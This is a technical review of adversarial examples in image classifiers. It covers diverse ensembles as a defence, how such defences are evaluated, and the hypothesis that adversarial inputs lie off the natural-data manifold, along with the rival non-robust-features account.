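# Diverse ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples, and the hypothesis that adversarial inputs lie off the natural-data manifold

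## Adversarial examples, ensembles and how defences are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually an image. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the wider field to work on fooling spam filters in 2004, but it grew quickly only after 2013, when researchers found the effect in deep neural networks. Researchers have since proposed many defences, most of which failed under rigorous testing.

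One proposed defence is a diverse ensemble, a group of models that answer together and are trained jointly, with a term in the training objective that rewards a specified difference between them. One version aims to make the members agree on natural inputs and disagree on all others. It assumes that natural inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional set within the space of all possible inputs, called the natural-data manifold, and that adversarial inputs lie away from it. If this is right, disagreement among the members might reveal an attack. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, counted this hypothesis as one of several competing explanations for adversarial examples, none of which had consensus support.

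### Small perturbations and the attacks that find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, give a wrong label of their choosing. Changes that are very hard to see made it label assorted pictures "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

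A precise definition needs a limit on the change. Write $c(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to an input $x$, and $c^*(x)$ for the true one. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') \neq c^*(x),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is a small budget. Two distances dominate. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small even if many pixels move a little. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel gets the same allowance and all of them may use it. A common L-infinity budget is 0.031, which lets each pixel shift by about 8 of its 256 brightness levels.

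The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. That is reasonable for small $\epsilon$, but the norm does not guarantee it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm-bounded attackers match real threats poorly. They still defend testing against them, arguing that a model that fails against these attackers will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Withstanding norm-bounded attacks is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand realistic ones.

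Tests of ensembles often use three attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step to maximise a linear approximation of the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) within an L-infinity limit on the perturbation. Projected gradient descent maximises the loss itself over many small steps, and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation together with a term that shrinks as the model's score for a wrong class rises relative to its score for the right one.

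These attacks differ a good deal in strength, and this has misled people about how well defences work. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had apparently cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then fooled distilled networks on 100% of images. The defence had stopped the existing attacks without removing the adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method is the weakest of the three attacks, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it alone, since its inventors designed it for speed and as an illustration.

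The main defence of a single model is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Adversarial training has an inner part, which finds the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ for each training input $x$ with label $y$, and an outer part, which adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a model trained this way kept 46% accuracy against projected gradient descent. The result is old, but adversarial training is still the obvious baseline for an ensemble.

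### What the attacker knows

Any robustness figure assumes something about the attacker's knowledge. An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence exists and attacks the model as if it were undefended. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to query it or know its training data. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design an attack specifically against it, including any detector.

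White-box and adaptive attacks are easy to confuse. A stock attack run with full access to a defended model's weights is white-box, but it isn't adaptive because it doesn't take the defence into account. Suppose an ensemble rejects inputs on which its members disagree. An oblivious attacker might perturb an image against one member. A stock white-box attack would target the averaged output and ignore the rejection rule. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that makes all the members predict the same wrong label, so that they never disagree.

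Carlini and colleagues hold that only the adaptive test provides much evidence that a defence works. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. They see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker, and call resistance to it a bare minimum. Attackers can read about any published defence, which supports applying this standard even to defences meant for everyday use, where many attackers will be lazy.

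Gradient masking can also make a model look more robust than it is. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A defence can, by accident or design, make the gradient unreliable without removing any adversarial examples, so the attack fails to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one year of a leading conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven depended on gradient masking. New attacks overcame six of the seven completely, including a method for detecting adversarial examples, and one partially. The six ended with accuracies between 0% and 9%.

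Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that help readers spot problems in published results. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random guessing near an input finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture should always succeed, because it can replace the picture entirely, so an attack that fails under these conditions is broken.

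### Transferability and the standard ensemble

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. This tendency, called transferability, lets a black-box attacker build a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the real target. Such attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, kept 64% accuracy against black-box and transfer attacks, compared with 46% against the direct attack. Transferability also matters for ensembles, because if an example made for one member fools the rest, the other members may add little protection.

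Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and a third network, with the same shape as the first, on the second half. They then made adversarial examples for the first network and enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1. These examples fooled the network trained on the same data 98% of the time and the one trained on different data 43% of the time, while random noise of the same size caused errors of under 3%. At the original, smaller perturbation size, the two transfer rates were only 26.2% and 5.9%, so transfer depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. These were tiny networks on an easy task, but the results suggest that an ensemble is a weaker defence when all its members learn from the same data.

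Goodfellow and colleagues argued that separate models share mistakes because neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, and linear classifiers fitted to the same task end up with similar weights. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear-type classifier. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) instead attributes shared mistakes to patterns in the data that do predict the label but break under small changes, and argues that models trained on samples of the same data tend to learn the same patterns. Both accounts imply that training from a new random starting point will do little to make a model err differently. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), still lists similar features, weights and decision boundaries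 as rival explanations.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, however. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a task on which they do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. It may therefore be possible to reduce transfer through training, which is the aim of diversity losses.

A standard ensemble does not do this. Its members train separately from different random starts, and the ensemble either averages their output probabilities and picks the highest, or takes a vote. This works well on ordinary errors. Suppose three members each err on 10% of inputs, independently. A majority vote then errs only when at least two of them do, or 2.8% of the time. If all three err on the same inputs, the vote still errs 10% of the time, so the extra members don't improve accuracy.

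The same holds for averages. Treat each member's error as a random quantity with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the average over $M$ members is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks the second term but does not change the first. On natural inputs $\rho$ may be modest, but an attacker searches for inputs on which the members fail together.

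Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging the predictions of several networks protects against adversarial examples. They trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, and attacked them using the fast gradient sign method with a large L-infinity budget of 0.25. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on examples aimed at all twelve networks and 87.9% on examples aimed at only one. The other eleven networks therefore corrected almost nothing, even though the attack was weak. This single 2014 experiment on handwritten digits cannot establish how every standard ensemble behaves, but it is evidence against the view that adding more networks is enough to give protection.

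### Correcting an input and rejecting it

A defence can try to label a perturbed input correctly, or it can try to notice the perturbation and refuse to answer. People often discuss the two as if they were one goal, and a system can be good at one and hopeless at the other. Goodfellow and colleagues supply an example. They tested a radial basis function network, an older kind of model that responds strongly only near particular points it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, which is dreadful. But its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits, so a simple confidence threshold would have caught many of them. A more modern network in the same test misclassified 89.4%, at an average confidence of 97.6%. (Nobody in that test was trying to make the older network confident and wrong.)

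For the first goal, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated size. Ordinary test accuracy can't replace it, because a model can score perfectly on random test points and still make mistakes close to them. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and saw no mistakes on 20 million random points. A search for mistakes still found them, on average 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere, whose radius is 1. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, which is accuracy under the worst perturbation within the allowed size. Finding that perturbation usually takes too much computation, so a better attack can lower the reported number.

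Evaluating a defence that can reject inputs requires more than one measure. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the system rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Accuracy on accepted inputs is the share of those inputs that it labels correctly.

Accuracy on the inputs a detector accepts means little unless one also knows how common attacks are. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and rejects 5% of clean inputs, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, it stops 90 attacks and misses 10. It also rejects 495 clean inputs, so only about 15% of its rejections are attacks. If the classifier labels 95% of accepted clean inputs correctly and gets every attack wrong, accuracy on accepted inputs is 94.9%, compared with 94.1% without the detector. If half of the inputs are attacks, the same detector gives 86%, compared with 47.5% without it.

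A defence that stops 90% of attacks still lets at least one through about 65% of the time if an attacker makes ten independent attempts.

Both rates also depend on a threshold, which for an ensemble is the amount of disagreement that triggers a rejection. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots this trade-off across all thresholds, rather than a single favourable point. They also note that some applications cannot reject inputs just because they are noisy. For example, a car that relies on a camera must still interpret the unusual images it produces in heavy rain.

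An attack on a defence that can reject inputs succeeds only if the system accepts the input and mislabels it. A detection rate measured on oblivious attacks doesn't show how often both can happen, because those attacks weren't designed to evade the detector. Measuring this requires an adaptive attack, in which the same perturbation is designed to meet both conditions.

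## What the hypothesis claims about natural and adversarial inputs

Using disagreement to detect attacks rests on four premises:

- Natural inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.
- Training constrains a model's outputs on and near that manifold, and barely constrains them anywhere else.
- Adversarial inputs lie off the manifold.
- Models with different training can therefore behave differently on adversarial inputs, even if they agree on natural ones.

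Together these amount to assuming that a trained model has a safety space, a region around the manifold where its outputs are reliable, and that attacks work by moving inputs outside it. The literature calls this the off-manifold hypothesis, though strictly the name covers only the claim about where adversarial inputs lie. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses this name and notes that the idea has received little attention. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, states the claim in statistical terms, saying that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than the training data, and calls for more empirical evidence.

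A lot depends on how strongly one reads the claim. The strong version holds that all adversarial inputs are off-manifold, so a single adversarial input on the manifold refutes it. The weak version holds only that the smallest perturbations that change a model's label are mostly off-manifold. To make "mostly" precise, split a perturbation into a part that runs along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it:

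$$\delta = \delta_{\text{on}} + \delta_{\text{off}}.$$

The weak version then says that $\delta_{\text{off}}$ makes up most of the length of the smallest successful $\delta$.

Almost any perturbation passes that test if the manifold has few enough dimensions. A random direction in $n$ dimensions has about $k/n$ of its squared length along a $k$-dimensional manifold. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) ran synthetic experiments with $n = 3072$ and $k = 128$, where a random perturbation is about 4.9 times as long as its on-manifold part. We can conclude that the model is especially weak in off-manifold directions only if the ratio for an attack is higher than that.

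The weak version may be enough for a defender, provided no on-manifold perturbation within the attacker's budget changes the label. If one does, an attacker can stay on the manifold by using a larger perturbation.

The word "near" is also a problem, because photographs contain sensor noise and so sit slightly off any thin surface. A safety space thick enough to include ordinary noise may also include adversarial images, whose perturbations can be much smaller, as they were in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on digits. In that case, distance from the manifold can't separate natural images from adversarial ones, so the hypothesis has to be about the direction of the perturbation.

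### The manifold and its codimension

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static. A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, such as a curve (one dimension) or a surface (two). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give each class its own manifold and treat the natural-data manifold as the union of these. If a manifold has $k$ dimensions within a space of $d$, its codimension is $d - k$, the number of independent directions that lead off it.

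Some evidence for low dimension comes from principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions along which data vary most. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels, the figures are 86 and 153. This is decent support for the premise, but the CIFAR-10 images need not lie in a 216-dimensional subspace, because the last 5% of their variance lies in the other 2,856 directions. The images vary very little in most of those directions.

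Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, doubt that natural images lie on one connected manifold. They argue that two natural images of the same class often have no path of natural images between them, so the natural images form many separate pieces. A neural network tends to connect the pieces of a class with fairly arbitrary bridges. This is compatible with the off-manifold hypothesis, since the bridges pass through regions that contain no natural images.

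### What training leaves undecided

A training loss is a sum over training inputs, so it does not directly restrict the model's output on other inputs. Fan and Yezzi illustrate this with a step function that is 0 up to 0.5 and 1 above it. They fitted it once from 40,000 samples close to the step and once from 40,000 samples divided between the two ends of the range, and the learned curves had different shapes. The samples at the ends contain no information about where the step is, so the fitting procedure determines its position.

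A linear example shows how this freedom can create adversarial inputs. Suppose every input has 1,001 coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the other 1,000 are always zero. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Let the weight on the first coordinate be 1, and let each of the others be 0.1, left over from initialisation (the random setting of weights before training). The score is

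$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.1\sum_{j=2}^{1001} x_j.$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the coordinate it multiplies. For 1,000 of the weights, that coordinate is zero in every training input, so they never change unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. These weights have no effect on the classifier's accuracy, which is perfect on its data.

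A natural input with $x_1 = 1$ has a score of 1. An attacker who moves along the data has to lower $x_1$ to 0 to reach the boundary, an L2 distance of 1. An attacker who moves off the data can instead leave $x_1$, which carries all the information about the class, unchanged and lower each unused coordinate by $t$. This lowers the score by $100t$, so the label flips when $t$ is just over 0.01. The perturbation then has an L2 length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.316, and an L-infinity length of about 0.01, compared with 1 in both norms for the attack along the data.

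The shortest perturbation of all moves every coordinate in proportion to its weight. It has length 0.302, and 91% of its squared length is off-manifold. This matches the weak version of the hypothesis because the perturbation is mostly but not entirely off-manifold.

This result depends on the number of unused coordinates. With only ten, the boundary would be 3.16 away in the off-manifold direction, further than along the data. With 100, the two distances would be equal, and with 10,000, the off-manifold distance would be 0.1. The result also depends on the amount of training. If the first weight grew to 10, the distance to the boundary would stay at 1 along the data, but the off-manifold distance would increase to 3.16.

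That may help to explain an awkward result from one of Shamir and colleagues' synthetic experiments. They mapped a 128-dimensional cube linearly into 3,072 dimensions, split it into two classes with a flat boundary, and trained a network to 97% accuracy. An attack step was on average 1.0001 times as long as its on-manifold part, so it lay almost entirely within the data subspace. They had expected this, reasoning that off-manifold directions don't help a network when both the data and the true boundary are linear. Curved synthetic data gave steps that were almost perpendicular to the manifold. So leftover weights make off-manifold attacks possible, but they don't guarantee that these are the smallest attacks that work.

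### A theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues proved that the same mechanism works in a simple neural network. The network takes $d$ inputs and has one hidden layer of $m$ rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

and its sign is the predicted label. The theorem assumes that all training inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$ of codimension $\ell$. Gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights $w_i$, which start from Gaussian values with variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, and there is no weight decay. The theorem makes no assumption about how many training inputs there are or how they sit within $P$.

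Every training input lies in $P$, so the part of each $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ receives no gradient and stays at its random starting value. The output therefore keeps a random slope in the directions perpendicular to $P$. At a point of $P$ where $k$ units are active, this slope has magnitude at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$.

A steep slope at one point suggests that an adversarial example is nearby, but the slope might change on the way to it. Melamed and colleagues therefore also construct a perturbation $z$, perpendicular to $P$, and prove that with high probability it flips the label of a given point $x_0$ in $P$. For a point with a positive score its length satisfies

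$$\|z\| \le 8\sqrt{2}\; N(x_0)\, \frac{m}{k'}\, \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units with negative output weights. (The case of a negative score is symmetrical.) The bound shrinks as the codimension grows. If $k'$ and $\ell$ are fixed fractions of $m$ and $d$, the bound is a constant times the network's output. For the training points closest to misclassification, that output grows at most like a power of $\log d$, while the length of a typical input grows like $\sqrt{d}$. In high dimensions the perturbation is thus small relative to the input. Its direction depends on the label but not otherwise on the input, so a single pattern, suitably scaled, can flip any point in $P$ with a given label.

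The theorem also requires

$$\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d),$$

and this is very restrictive. With natural logarithms and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it allows at most eight hidden units, because nine would need a codimension of 3,181. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. The constants are loose as well. If the output is 1 and a quarter of the units count towards $k'$, the bound is at least 45, while an input whose coordinates are all about 1 in size has a length of only about 55. The theorem is good evidence about the mechanism and about how it scales with dimension. It can't say how small the perturbations are for a network that anyone would use.

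If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues show that starting from smaller weights reduces the off-manifold slope proportionally, and that weight decay shrinks the leftover part by a constant factor at every training step. When they used smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST digits compressed to 32 dimensions, the decision boundary moved away from the data in off-manifold directions but hardly moved within the data subspace.

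People routinely train real image classifiers with weight decay, yet these classifiers remain vulnerable. Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so few weights stay entirely untrained. No one yet knows whether anything like the theorem holds on a curved manifold, where the perpendicular directions change from place to place and a weight that does nothing at one training point may matter at another.

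### Pockets, tilted boundaries and dimples

Researchers have offered several explanations for why adversarial inputs would lie off the natural-data manifold. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that they sit in pockets of low probability. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, describes image space as densely filled with such pockets. Ordinary sampling would almost never land in one, yet every image would have one close by. This fits the finding that random noise rarely fools a classifier while a deliberate search nearly always does. Why the pockets exist remains unexplained. An input can also have low probability without being off the manifold, as a genuine photograph of a very unusual scene does.

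Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the pockets with a single tilted boundary. In their picture, the sampled data lie on a submanifold, and the boundary between classes crosses it at a shallow angle, so it stays close to the data over a long stretch. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) describes the tilt as running along directions in which the data vary little. The linear example is an extreme case, because the leftover weights tilt the boundary about 72 degrees from the ideal, which is a right angle to the data axis.

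Boundary tilting differs from the leftover-weights account in that a model may use the small variance in a low-variance direction to separate the last few difficult training points. The tilt is then a form of overfitting. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation, a heavy penalty on large weights, makes a linear classifier pick the class whose average is nearest to the input, and adversarial examples are then at their weakest. With very little regularisation, the model overfits by tilting, and strong adversarial examples appear.

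Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument doesn't depend on a tilt. They consider an attacker who can move any point on the manifold by up to $\epsilon$. A robust classifier must then be correct throughout the tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. Because the tube has all $d$ dimensions and the manifold has only $k$, a model can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still be wrong in much of the tube.

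Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate how little of the tube a training set can cover. Suppose the manifold is a flat two-dimensional sheet, and balls around training points on a grid just cover it. By their general formula, the balls fill at most $\pi/d$ of the tube's volume in $d$ dimensions, which is about 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.3% in 1,000. Adversarial training aims for correct answers inside such balls, and these guarantee very little about the rest of the tube. They also give a case in which a learner with guarantees only inside such balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. These are worst-case results, because they allow the model to behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks generalise to some extent, but experiments are needed to measure how far they do so perpendicular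 to the manifold.

The dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues is a more specific claim about where neural networks place the boundary between classes. As an analogy, suppose all natural images lie on a flat sheet floating halfway up a room, with pictures of cats and pictures of guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues claim that the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, rather than standing upright like a wall that winds between the clusters. It dips just below the cats and rises just above the guacamole, and the network classifies everything above it as a cat.

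A later version of the paper divides training into two phases. In the first, a fast clinging phase, the boundary starts in a random position and each misclassified example pulls it towards the natural-data manifold, because the nearest way to correct the error is usually perpendicular to the manifold. In the second, a slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends to the correct side of each cluster. Shallow dimples are easier to fit than a boundary that winds between the clusters, and the network can keep them shallow by making its output change steeply in the perpendicular direction.

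This would explain why adversarial perturbations can be tiny, since the network's output changes so steeply along them. It would also explain why they look like noise and not like guacamole, since they run perpendicular to the direction in which the real guacamole pictures lie. The model may also explain why making a network more robust often reduces its accuracy, since a network with gentler slopes needs deeper dimples with sharper bends around its training examples.

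Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in networks with two or three inputs, where one can draw the boundary. On CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This is weaker support, because the distance was already small before training began. Any explanation also has to predict a boundary close to every image, since that is what it means for adversarial examples to be everywhere. The model's distinguishing claim is that the shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the manifold.

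### Why models might disagree off the manifold

Malinin and Gales (2018) connect this geometry to detection in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, pointing out that a classifier's decision boundaries extend outside the manifold. An image may be far from every boundary along the manifold but quite close to one in a direction that leads off it.

They do not hold the strong version of the hypothesis. In their account, some adversarial inputs are natural images close to the original that the model gets wrong, or nearby images of another class. No defence can remove all of these, because the overlap between the classes limits how accurate any classifier can be.

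For the off-manifold inputs, they want a model that is certain where it has training data and uncertain everywhere else. An ensemble could provide this if its members agreed on familiar inputs and grew more diverse with distance from the training data. Let $p_i$ be the class probabilities given by member $i$ of $M$, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. One measure of disagreement is mutual information, which for an ensemble is

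$$H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H[p_i].$$

Suppose one member predicts with 100% probability that an image shows a cat, and another predicts with 100% probability that it shows a dog. Their average prediction is 50% for each, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both members instead predict 50% for each, the average has the same entropy but the disagreement is 0. The measure therefore distinguishes conflict between members from uncertainty they share.

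Malinin and Gales argue that if training has determined a model's behaviour on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, it will be hard to change the predicted class without raising the uncertainty, because an attacker can exploit only the inputs where the behaviour is still undetermined. They also say that it is difficult in practice to control an ordinary Bayesian ensemble's behaviour in this way. Their proposal, the Prior Network, is a single network that learns to be confident on one set of images and uncertain on another.

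Under their account, photographs from other collections lie on the manifold of natural images but outside the region that the training data cover. A detector that works as intended would therefore raise false alarms by rejecting these untampered photographs too.

The dimpled manifold model creates a more serious difficulty. Shamir and colleagues suggest that networks with different architectures and random starts end up with almost the same boundary near the manifold, and differ mainly far from it. Adversarial examples are close to the manifold, so if this is right, models that differ only in their random starts will tend to make the same mistakes on them. Any useful disagreement would then have to come from training the members to differ in the thin layer around the data. Shamir and colleagues list transferability as the main problem their model leaves open. The linear example suggests instead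 that different random starts can lead to different mistakes, because each model's weakness there comes from its own starting weights.

### The rival account: predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues precisely define the predictive but fragile patterns that they blame for adversarial examples. A feature, written $f(x)$, is any number that can be computed from an input, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The feature is predictive if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is non-robust if an attacker can make that average zero or negative by changing each input slightly. A faint texture that cats have slightly more often than dogs might be such a feature. People don't notice it, but training a classifier only for accuracy encourages it to use the texture, which an attacker can then erase or replace with the texture of another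 class.

In the main experiment supporting this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter every training image slightly, so that the network classified each bird as a cat, each cat as a deer, and so on through the classes. They gave each altered image the network's new label, so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images, where it classified a large fraction of the cats as cats.

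The model can't have learned this from what people see in the pictures, because every picture of a cat in its training set had the label "deer". The perturbations must have contained something that also helps to classify real cats. This is surprising if perturbations only exploit a model's arbitrary behaviour where no natural data lie, but expected if they consist of real features of the target class.

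Shamir and colleagues reply that dimples can produce the same result. In the earlier example of the room with cats and guacamole, suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance $\epsilon$ below the cats and $\epsilon$ above the guacamole. An attack pushes each cat down by $2\epsilon$, where it is labelled guacamole, and lifts each guacamole by $2\epsilon$, where it is labelled cat. A second network trained on these points needs a boundary above the lowered cats and below the lifted guacamole. If it also makes dimples of depth $\epsilon$, its boundary ends up almost exactly where the first network's was, so it labels the original pictures correctly.

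The reply shows that the experiment doesn't refute the off-manifold hypothesis, but the reply works only if the second network makes dimples of less than $2\epsilon$ in the same perpendicular direction as the first. The room has only one perpendicular direction, so the two networks' dimples match automatically. When there are thousands, the model gives no firm reason why both networks should make dimples in the same one. The features account gives a simple reason, which is that both networks learned the same patterns from natural data.

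Shamir and colleagues think the two accounts may be compatible, with non-robust features corresponding roughly to off-manifold directions. This correspondence doesn't hold for the 1,000 unused coordinates of the linear example, because a feature has to vary among natural inputs to predict their labels, and those coordinates don't vary at all. It is more plausible for directions in which natural data vary a little, which are the ones boundary tilting involves.

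Now suppose that in the linear example each of the 1,000 extra coordinates is +0.005 in one class and −0.005 in the other, instead of zero. The coordinates then predict the label perfectly, and training pushes all their weights in the same direction, whatever their starting values. Shifting each coordinate by 0.01 towards the opposite class gives it that class's normal value. The same shift flips the predicted label for every model that relies on these coordinates heavily enough.

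The two accounts therefore make different predictions. If attacks are mainly off-manifold, moving an attacked image back to the nearest point on the manifold should restore its label, and ensemble members that behave differently off the manifold should disagree about the attacked image. If attacks mainly use non-robust features, part of the perturbation should survive that move, and members trained on the same data should tend to give the same wrong label. Testing these predictions requires knowing where the manifold is, and *When adversarial examples are excusable* calls it "incredibly hard" to decide whether a given point is on the manifold of natural images.

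## Whether adversarial inputs do lie off the natural-data manifold

Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural photographs, so nobody can check directly whether an attacked photograph has left it. Some early work on detection assumed that it had. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) starts from the premise that a perturbation that makes no meaningful change to a picture must push it off the manifold. The question is also vague for photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that different lenses corrupt images in different ways and that compression leaves its own traces, and people would call all of the resulting images natural.

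### Stand-ins for the manifold

Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the natural-data manifold. One is the manifold of a synthetic dataset, in which a program generates every image from a known set of numbers called latent variables. These act as coordinates on the manifold, so changing them moves an image along it, and researchers can calculate how far any other image is from it. Findings about synthetic data can be exact, but they may not hold for photographs.

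The alternative is to estimate the manifold from real images. The crudest estimate is a flat surface through an image and its nearest neighbours in the dataset. Shamir and colleagues instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, to split perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Another option is to train a generative model to produce images like those in its training set, and treat everything it can produce as the manifold. Any of these estimates can leave out some genuine images, which then look off-manifold, or include unnatural ones, which an attack can reach and still count as on-manifold.

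A density model avoids the need for a surface by giving every image a probability density, with low density taken as a sign that the image is off the manifold. It needs a cut-off instead. So do diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) points out that adding noise gives every possible image a positive density, so that no image is strictly excluded. It defines the manifold at noise level $t$ as

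$$\mathcal{M}_t = \{x : p_t(x) \ge \epsilon_t\},$$

where $p_t$ is the density of images with that much noise and $\epsilon_t$ is a threshold. Whether an image is off-manifold then depends partly on the threshold.

*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes a compromise that uses an autoencoder to build an artificial manifold of handwritten digits and treats it as the true one. An image's distance from this manifold is its distance to the nearest of 1,000 points on it. The experiment concerned image generation, but the same method could give researchers fairly realistic images for testing attacks.

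### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used both synthetic and estimated manifolds. Their synthetic dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. They attacked test images with projected gradient descent, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and stopping as soon as the label changed. For each attacked image $\tilde{x}$ they then searched for the closest point on the manifold, $\pi(\tilde{x})$, keeping the typeface and letter fixed. This was almost always the original image $x$, so that

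$$\|\tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x})\|_2 \approx \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 = \|\delta\|_2.$$

The perturbation therefore lay almost entirely off the manifold. They got the same result on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they estimated the manifold near each image from its 50 nearest neighbours. Many background pixels in EMNIST never vary, so an attack that changes them produces an image that the data could not contain.

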